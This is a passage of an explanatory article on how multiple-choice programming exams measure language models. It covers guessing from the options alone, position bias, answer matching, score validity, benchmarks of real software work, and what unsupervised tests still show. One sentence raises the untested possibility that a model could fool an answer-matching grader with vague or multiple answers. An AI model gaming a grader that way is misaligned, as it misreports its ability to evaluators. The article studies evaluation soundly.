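2. Rotate the options, so that a favourite letter can't pass for a clue.
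3. Leave out true/false questions, whose options contain no information.
4. Compare the average score with the chance score, then read the questions that the model got right in every order.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option from the options alone. They then tested it on questions it hadn't seen in that training. The last column applies the correction for guessing.

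| Benchmark | Chance score | Options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shows how hard these clues are to remove. In the first version, a test taker could do well by picking the odd one out. A revised version left only one wrong option per question, but a trained model still found a difference between right and wrong answers.

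These scores reflect the benchmarks more than the models taking them, because ordinary models haven't had this training. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro's options with the training and 23% without it.

Stronger models can find clues in the options without special training. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% on the Ukrainian exam from the options alone. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had guessed correctly in at least five of eight attempts, which left 8,128 questions. Haiku scored only 20.4% on these, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, also without seeing the questions. Removing the questions that one model can guess therefore doesn't stop a better model from guessing the rest well. Similarly, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Chandak and colleagues scored 87% from the options alone, and 93% on a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems.

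The same legal study includes an exam whose options don't give away the answers. They are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. Programming exams can use this format too, as in the Carnegie Mellon question whose options are "Program 1" to "Program 4".

The wording of the prompt can change what an options-only test measures. Cocchieri and colleagues told models that they had been trained on the dataset and should recall the answer from memory. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B typically scored 40% to 50% on four-option questions, but those scores reflect both clues in the options and any prior exposure to the dataset. In one case, GPT-5-mini inferred from four options about foot treatments which condition the question was probably about, and chose correctly. In another, it guessed that the question was about the wrong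 part of the body but still chose the correct option.

### Whether the model uses the clues

An options-only run shows that a shortcut was available, but Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that models don't necessarily take it. When a model can see the code, it may trace the code and never use the clue in the options. Some of the questions that are easy to guess may also be easy to answer properly. So if a model scores 40% from the options alone and 90% with the questions, it doesn't follow that 40 of its 90 points came from shortcuts.

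A better test keeps the options and changes the question so that a different option is correct. In the running example, suppose the options are "runtime error", 0, 1.6 and 2. With inputs 2 and 4, the correct answer is "runtime error". With inputs 10 and 4, it is 2. A model that relies on the options alone has the same information both times, so if it gives the same answer, it gets at most one right. Over many such pairs, the share with both answers correct is therefore much harder to inflate with shortcuts than ordinary accuracy.

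### Changing the options

The effect of "None of the above" depends on which option it replaces. If it replaces the correct one, the model has to reject every other answer. In Cocchieri and colleagues' tests, this change lowered scores more than any other version did, with GPT-5-mini falling from about 90% to 64%. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), offers a possible reason: models may choose the option that seems least wrong. That strategy works on ordinary questions but leads to a distractor here.

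If "none of the above" replaces a distractor instead, the model can still recognise the correct option. The question may become easier, because it has one fewer specific wrong answer, or harder for a model that has low confidence in its own result. An exam that uses the phrase should make it correct about as often as any other option, so that the phrase isn't itself a clue.

More distractors lower the chance score, but they don't always make the answer harder to guess. MMLU-Pro increased MMLU's four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra ones, which lowered the chance score from 25% to 10%. Yet the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, probably because distractors written by a language model have a recognisable style. CodeMMLU's code completion questions could have the same weakness, because the correct option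 is HumanEval's published solution and language models wrote the others. An options-only run would show whether a model can tell the correct option from the others.

Rewriting the distractors to look more convincing can go too far. When Ovcharov tried it, the options-only score fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. With a score that low, the options still reveal something about the answer, since a test taker could do better than guessing by avoiding whichever option looks most plausible.

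For questions about a program's output, a safer approach is to base distractors on specific mistakes in tracing the code, as with the 0 and 1.6 above, and to reuse the same options with different inputs so that each option is correct once. The distractors are still tempting to someone who misreads the program, but the options alone no longer favour any answer.

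## What an exam score shows about programming ability

In 2023, GPT-4 answered about 84% of the Carnegie Mellon questions correctly. Anyone who concludes from this score that GPT-4 can program has taken four steps:

1. The score on these questions shows how well the model knows the subject they sample.
2. A model that can choose a correct answer can also produce one.
3. A model that can do exam exercises can do software work.
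4. A mark that shows competence in a person shows the same competence in a model.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score. The same score can be valid for one conclusion and nearly worthless for another, so each conclusion needs its own evidence.

### From the questions to the subject

The meaning of a score depends on which topics the questions cover. The Carnegie Mellon group's questions came from three Python courses, which run from variables and loops to object-oriented programming, web scraping and data analysis. A high score is therefore good evidence about introductory and intermediate Python, but no evidence about managing memory in C.

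Coverage can also be uneven within a set. All 48 true/false questions and all 13 fill-in-the-blank questions come from the third course, while almost half of the 110 output questions come from the first. A low score on true/false questions may therefore reflect the third course's material as much as the question format.

A researcher can test whether a set of questions reflects a wider ability by checking whether models that do well on it also do well elsewhere. Manh and colleagues did this within CodeMMLU and found a correlation of 0.61 between 43 models' ranks on the knowledge questions and their ranks on the coding tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They call this correlation "strong" in one sentence and "moderate" in the next. "Moderate" is more accurate, because rank on one part accounts for only about 37% (0.61 squared) of the variation in rank on the other.

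The combined figure may also hide a large difference in how strongly two kinds of knowledge relate to coding performance. CodeMMLU's summary table gives 24 models separate scores for syntactic questions (language syntax and libraries) and semantic ones (databases, software principles and other concepts). The row for QwenCoder2.5 32B is unusable because its four scores are identical to GPT-4o's, almost certainly through a copying error. Among the other 23 models, scores on the coding tasks have a correlation of about 0.82 with semantic scores and about zero with syntactic scores.

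GPT-3.5 scores higher than GPT-4o on the syntactic questions (61.7% to 50.6%) but lower on the coding tasks (45.3% to 53.9%). GPT-4o is unlikely to know less syntax than its predecessor, so errors in the answer key or in reading the replies may have made this part of the benchmark unreliable. Whatever the cause, these models' syntactic scores are almost no help in predicting how they do on the coding tasks.

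The coding tasks that Manh and colleagues describe as real-world problems are also multiple-choice questions, so even a perfect correlation with scores on these tasks would not show whether the models could write the code themselves.

### From choosing an answer to producing one

ChatGPT's wrong choice of "Very bad input...", described earlier, shows that choosing and producing can come apart. This was the program:

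```python
try:
    value = input("Enter a value: ")   # the user enters 0
    print(int(value) / len(value))
except ZeroDivisionError:
    print("Very bad input...")
```

The correct output is 0.0, because `input` returns the text `"0"`, which has a length of 1. If the user enters 44, the program divides 44 by 2 and prints 22.0. The message about bad input can never appear, because only an empty entry has a length of zero, and `int` raises a different error for it before any division.

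Savelka asked each of three OpenAI models to explain a program line by line, write it from an English description, and choose its output for the input 0 from two options.

| Model | Explained the program | Wrote the program | Chose the right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A teacher who saw a student choose "Very bad input..." would suspect several misunderstandings. The student might think that `value` is a number, but would then also have to be wrong about `len`, which doesn't accept numbers. If the same student then explained the program correctly and wrote it unaided, the teacher would treat the wrong answer as a slip. This inference works because people usually learn these skills together. To write the program, a student has to know what each line does, and someone who knows that can normally work out what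 the program does with one input.

The inference failed for GPT-3.5, probably because the exam question required it to work out that `"0"` has a length of 1, while explaining and writing the program did not. GPT-3.5 explained that the program divides the number by the length of the input, which is true whatever the input is. The program also contains a strong false clue, since a 0 next to a handler for division by zero usually means that the handler will run. Asking GPT-3.5 for the length of `"0"` alone, or for the output when the user enters 44, would help to test whether these are the reasons it failed.

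One program is weak evidence, and GPT-4 had an even chance of guessing correctly between two options. But the example shows that a model can write correct code and fail to choose the correct answer about it.

### The same problems with and without options

Manh and colleagues compared writing code with choosing it on a larger scale. In HumanEval, a model writes a function, which is then tested. CodeMMLU's code completion questions use the same problems, but the model picks the correct function from four options. Models often solved a problem in one format and failed it in the other, and Manh and colleagues describe the agreement between formats as unexpectedly low.

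CodeMMLU suggests that benchmarks like HumanEval may overestimate how well models understand code, because a model can reproduce a leaked solution, while choosing between programs takes complex reasoning. But CodeMMLU uses the published solution as the correct option, so a model that remembers it well enough to write it should also have a good chance of recognising it.

Position bias offers a simpler explanation for many of the disagreements. Phind-CodeLlama-34B wrote correct solutions to 72.0% of the HumanEval problems. It chose the correct option 6.1% of the time when that option was at A, and 90.9% of the time when it was at B. The results in two formats can agree on at most this share of problems:

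highest possible agreement = 1 − |accuracy when writing − accuracy when choosing|

Moving the correct option from A to B raises Phind-CodeLlama's limit from 34% to 81% without changing the model's knowledge of code.

GPT-4o has much less position bias, yet it scored 90.2% on HumanEval and averaged only 75.0% over the four positions. The prompt and the extraction rule are more likely causes of this gap. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions rose from 67.7% to 86.6% with the few-shot prompt, which removes most of the gap. Unreadable replies also lower agreement in the same way as real mistakes.

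Some of the gap may be genuine, because choosing between four similar functions without running them can be harder than writing one. The model has to find the flaw in each of the three wrong options, but it needs only one working approach to write a function. A fair comparison would rotate the options, use several prompts, report the number of unreadable replies and compare the results problem by problem.

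### Answer matching

*Answer matching* removes the options but keeps most of the marking automatic. The model under test receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, that answer and the reference answer from the key, and classifies the two answers as equivalent or not. In the running example, the reference answer is "The code causes a runtime error", so "It raises a `ZeroDivisionError`" should match and "It prints 8.0" should not.

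Matching an answer to a reference is easier than judging it without one, because the matcher doesn't need to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer the problems. A rule-based program can mark these answers reliably, so they used its marks as the standard and measured agreement with them by *Scott's pi*, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

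| Method | Agreement with the rule-based marks |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text after the question alone | 0.07 |

If each method marks half of the answers correct, a pi of 0.26 means that they agree on 63% of problems, and 0.97 means 98.5%. The figure for multiple choice is low because a model's choice poorly predicts whether the same model can produce the answer, not because the chosen letters were marked wrongly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option but couldn't reach the answer without seeing the options.

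The true/false row shows how an accurate total can mislead. That method estimated the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often credited the model for the wrong problems.

Chandak and colleagues also compared the methods with human grading on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and that both human graders considered specific enough to answer without options. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. Models judging without a reference agreed less with the graders, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple choice agreed least.

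Removing the answer options also lowered accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions by more than 20 points and changed the rankings of several models. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while some open models fell.

Options made the mathematics and science questions easier, but CodeMMLU found that GPT-4o did worse at choosing code than at writing it. A model can check its calculation against a list of possible numbers and detect an error if its result isn't listed, whereas with four similar programs it has to analyse all four. So a multiple-choice score can overestimate or underestimate what a model can produce, depending on the task.

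### The case for reform and the case for multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that multiple choice should stop being the standard format for testing language models. Their main objection is that picking an answer tests *validation*, the ability to judge existing answers, while writing and coding require generation. Models aren't consistent between the two, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

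Multiple choice is common in benchmarks but differs from most of what people ask models to do. It makes up 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 79% of those on a leaderboard of open models. In a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, only an estimated 7.2% of requests ask for an evaluation or comparison. The rest mostly ask for free text, including code.

Their remaining objection comes from research on students. Teachers find it fairly easy to write multiple-choice questions that test recall, understanding and simple application, but hard to write ones that test whether students can analyze or create something new. Students sometimes choose the right option and then show in a written answer that they haven't understood.

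Balepur and colleagues propose two replacements. In one, the model gives a short answer without seeing options, as in answer matching. In the other, it chooses an option and justifies the choice, and the examiner marks both. In their example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are forms of, and it picks "fuel" but correctly explains that all three are forms of energy. It would get partial credit for the explanation, where an ordinary exam would give it none. GPT-3.5's answer about the input 0 is a similar case. However, examiners would need a reliable way to mark explanations, which may be persuasive but false, or true but unrelated to how the model chose.

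Multiple choice became popular because it is cheap to mark. The American educator Frederick Kelly introduced it in a reading test in 1914, and machines later took over the marking. Language models' multiple-choice replies are also cheap to mark, but Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large matcher. Models wrote longer replies when they saw options, because they often solved the problem first and then reconsidered if their result wasn't listed.

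Multiple-choice answers take less work to mark than answers that need a human marker, so an exam can cover far more material. CodeMMLU has nearly 20,000 questions, while a benchmark that needs a detailed marking scheme for each question may have fewer than 20.

Marking is also objective. Once a script has extracted the letter, two examiners with the same key must give the same mark, and anyone can recalculate the score years later from the saved answers. A matcher can make mistakes, and if it is a commercial model, the company may withdraw it. Open models reduce this second problem because researchers can keep a copy.

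A model that answers with a single letter also can't sway the grader with its wording. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague replies or by giving several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under answer matching.

Balepur and colleagues also recommend keeping multiple choice for checking objective facts and comprehension, and for tasks that consist of comparing answers. Picking the better of two proposed fixes is a programming task of this last kind.

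### Which format suits which programming task

Programming has an advantage over most subjects because a computer can run the answer. Chandak and colleagues list coding among the tasks unsuited to answer matching. Two correct programs may share no lines, and running tests on them is more reliable than asking a model whether they are equivalent.

| Task | Better format | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
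| Recall facts from a large syllabus | Multiple choice | Compare the letter with the key |
| Pick the better of two fixes | Multiple choice | Compare the letter with the key, with the options in both orders |
| Predict what a program prints | Free answer | Compare with the output of a real run |
| Name or define a concept | Free answer | Answer matching |
| Write or repair a function | Code | Run tests that the model hasn't seen |
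| Explain code in a large project | Free answer | Human graders with a marking scheme |

Many existing questions are easy to convert to questions without options. For the 110 output questions from Carnegie Mellon, it is enough to remove the options, and the script can compare each reply with the program's output without a matcher. The 13 fill-in-the-blank questions can become small coding tasks with tests. But the 70 questions that ask which statement is true or false make no sense without the statements. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they removed those that depended on the options, and a larger share of the remaining questions were about science and engineering. Anyone who converts an exam should check that it still covers the same subject.

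### From exam questions to software work

An exam question gives all the necessary information in a few lines and is guaranteed to have an answer. A programmer may have to find the relevant code among thousands of files, work out what a colleague wants and decide when the result is good enough.

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested a task between these extremes. Twenty models gave free-text answers to 15 questions taken from discussions of proposed changes to real projects in Java, Python and C++. One question was whether replacing the `at` operation with square brackets would make a difference in a particular method that uses a C++ map, a structure that stores values under keys. In general it would, because `at` reports an error for a missing key, while square brackets add the key. A good answer should also point out that this code never looks up a missing key,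 and that the compiler forbids square brackets here because the method promises not to change the map.

The free-response version requires the model to produce these considerations itself, whereas a multiple-choice version would have to list them, and the model could then recognise them. Mohammed and colleagues spent an average of 12 hours writing the marking scheme for each question, and three of them marked every reply by hand.

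The models earned 60.2% of the points on average. Grok 4 came first with 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 68.5% and GPT-5 with 67.8%. Only Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 answered at least two questions fully correctly in all three trials. On average, the models made false statements in 58.3% of their answers. A multiple-choice exam can't detect such errors when the reply is a single letter.

GPT-5 passed all 30 of the software testing exams described earlier, but here there was at most one question out of 15 that it answered fully correctly in every trial. The tests cover different material, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the format, but it shows that passing many exams is weak evidence that a model can explain unfamiliar code.

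The percentages are easy to misread. Graders start from full marks and deduct points, with larger deductions for false claims than for omissions. Under the scheme for the map question, a reply with no relevant content would lose five of the seven points and still score 29%, which is something like the score from random guessing on a multiple-choice question. The benchmark also has too few questions, only 15, to separate the leading models. The models date mostly from 2025, so their scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

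Mohammed and colleagues also tried a language model as a grader. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its reliability was 0.71, compared with 0.99 for the human graders, and it was off by more than 20% in some cases. Long answers with several partly correct points are evidently harder to grade than the short ones in Chandak and colleagues' experiment.

The most direct evidence of how well models do whole pieces of work comes from employers who mark a model's output as they would a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a test at the research group Epoch AI. Its tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and they require models to gather context and use tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores are higher than results like these. Benchmarks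 favour work that is easy to grade, their makers often calibrate them against earlier models instead of people, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

Models with similar general scores can perform very differently on specific work. In a later round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's own work, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index can also be misleading about software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

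Much of Epoch's work isn't programming, and models do far better on software tasks that a computer can check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on such tasks by *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

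The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

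METR also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Six commercial models got perfect scores on Yeltekin's 60 code-tracing questions. A perfect score doesn't show whether a model can finish an hour of software work or a week of it, or whether it can decide what is worth building. Introductory exams like this one are still useful for finding weaknesses in small models, but for the strongest models they measure a skill that no longer limits what the model can do.

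### What a pass mark means for a model

Even if an exam closely matched a programmer's work, a pass mark set for people would not necessarily mean the same thing for a model. Teachers of Python Essentials 1 can accept its pass mark of 70% because they know roughly what a passing student is like. The student has usually followed the course, tends to miss the harder questions, and can do many things too basic to test.

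Exam writers leave those basic things out because nearly every student would get them right. No teacher would ask whether a commented-out line runs, yet GPT-4 once answered as though it did. GPT-3.5 apparently misjudged the effect of a one-character input in a program it could explain. An exam written for people tests for the mistakes that people make, so a model can pass it and still have weaknesses that the exam's writers never thought to look for.

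Recall is also weaker evidence of practical experience for a model than for a student. A student who remembers an obscure option of a Python tool has probably used it. The tool's manual may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, even if the model has never run the tool. If the training data also included the exam, the model may be recalling the exam answer.

A researcher can test whether a mark means the same for a model as for a student by comparing, for each question, the share of students who answered correctly with the share of repeated runs in which the model did. If the model's mistakes fall mainly on the questions that students find hard, the order of difficulty is similar for both. If the model fails questions that nearly all students get right, its total may mean something quite different from the same total earned by a student. The researcher could then have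 the model explain, write and trace each program behind those questions separately.

Wrong answers need the same caution, since they may result from extraction errors or a prompt that left the model no room to reason. It is worth asking a model to demonstrate a skill directly before concluding that the model lacks it.

### What the scores settle for teachers

A teacher who wants to know whether an unsupervised test is still safe can ignore most of these problems. If a model scores 90% on the course's own questions under conditions that students can reproduce, a student can score 90% by copying the model's answers. GPT-4 already reached passing scores in 2023, and the perfect scores of 2026 leave little doubt that students can pass introductory tests this way. An unsupervised multiple-choice test can help students practise, but a good mark on it no longer shows that the student knows the material.

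The scores don't measure how many students cheat or whether students who use models learn less. They also don't mean that multiple-choice exams have become useless for testing people. The weakness is the lack of supervision, which also affects take-home coding exercises.

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes an introductory course at the University of California San Diego whose teachers encouraged students to use GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The supervised final exam had three parts. A 90-minute paper, mostly multiple-choice and short-answer questions, counted for 70% of the exam. Students then had 45 minutes to write code without Copilot and another 45 minutes to solve a larger problem with it, each worth 15%.

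The exam included seven questions from an older international study. Students scored about the same as the earlier averages on most of them, and 11% higher on explaining the purpose of a piece of code in plain English. Vadaparty and colleagues could therefore still measure basic skills with conventional questions when the exam was supervised. The course had no comparison group taught without Copilot, so these results can't show how Copilot affected learning.

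Teachers who keep unsupervised tests should work out how far those tests could carry a student. Let *u* be their share of the final mark and *P* the pass mark. A student who copies perfect answers then needs only this score on the supervised part:

score needed = (*P* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

With a pass mark of 70%, a student who gets full marks on the unsupervised tests needs 62.5% on the supervised exam if those tests count for a fifth of the final mark, and 40% if they count for half. If the tests count for 70%, the student has passed before the exam begins. Requiring a separate pass on the supervised exam prevents students from passing the course after failing that exam, whatever the weights.

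Rewriting questions until today's model fails them is a poor strategy, because later models may answer them correctly. In 2023, GPT-4 was weak on questions with code, so a teacher might reasonably have added more of them, but current models answer them almost perfectly.

### Common claims and the evidence they need

The table assumes that the researcher has already checked the key, the extraction and the option order.

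| Claim | Does an exam score support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A student could pass this test by copying a model's answers | Yes, if the researcher used the tools and models that students have | A new run when the questions or models change |
| A good mark on an unsupervised test shows that the student knows the subject | No, once a model can pass the test | A supervised exam |
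| Model A does better than model B on questions like these | Yes, if the difference is larger than luck would explain | The same comparison under several prompts |
| The model knows introductory Python | Largely, for the topics covered | New questions, and options-only runs to rule out guessing |
| The model can trace code | Partly | Free answers on changed inputs, with tools off |
| The model can write working code | Weakly | Programs that pass tests the model hasn't seen |
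| The model can explain unfamiliar code reliably | No | Free answers about real projects, marked for false statements |
| The model can do a programmer's job | No | Whole tasks from real work, marked by the employer's standard |
| The model understands programming as well as a student with the same mark | No | Students' results on each question, and separate tests of explaining, writing and tracing |
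| The model failed the question, so it lacks the skill | No | The full reply, a run with room to reason, and a direct test of the skill |
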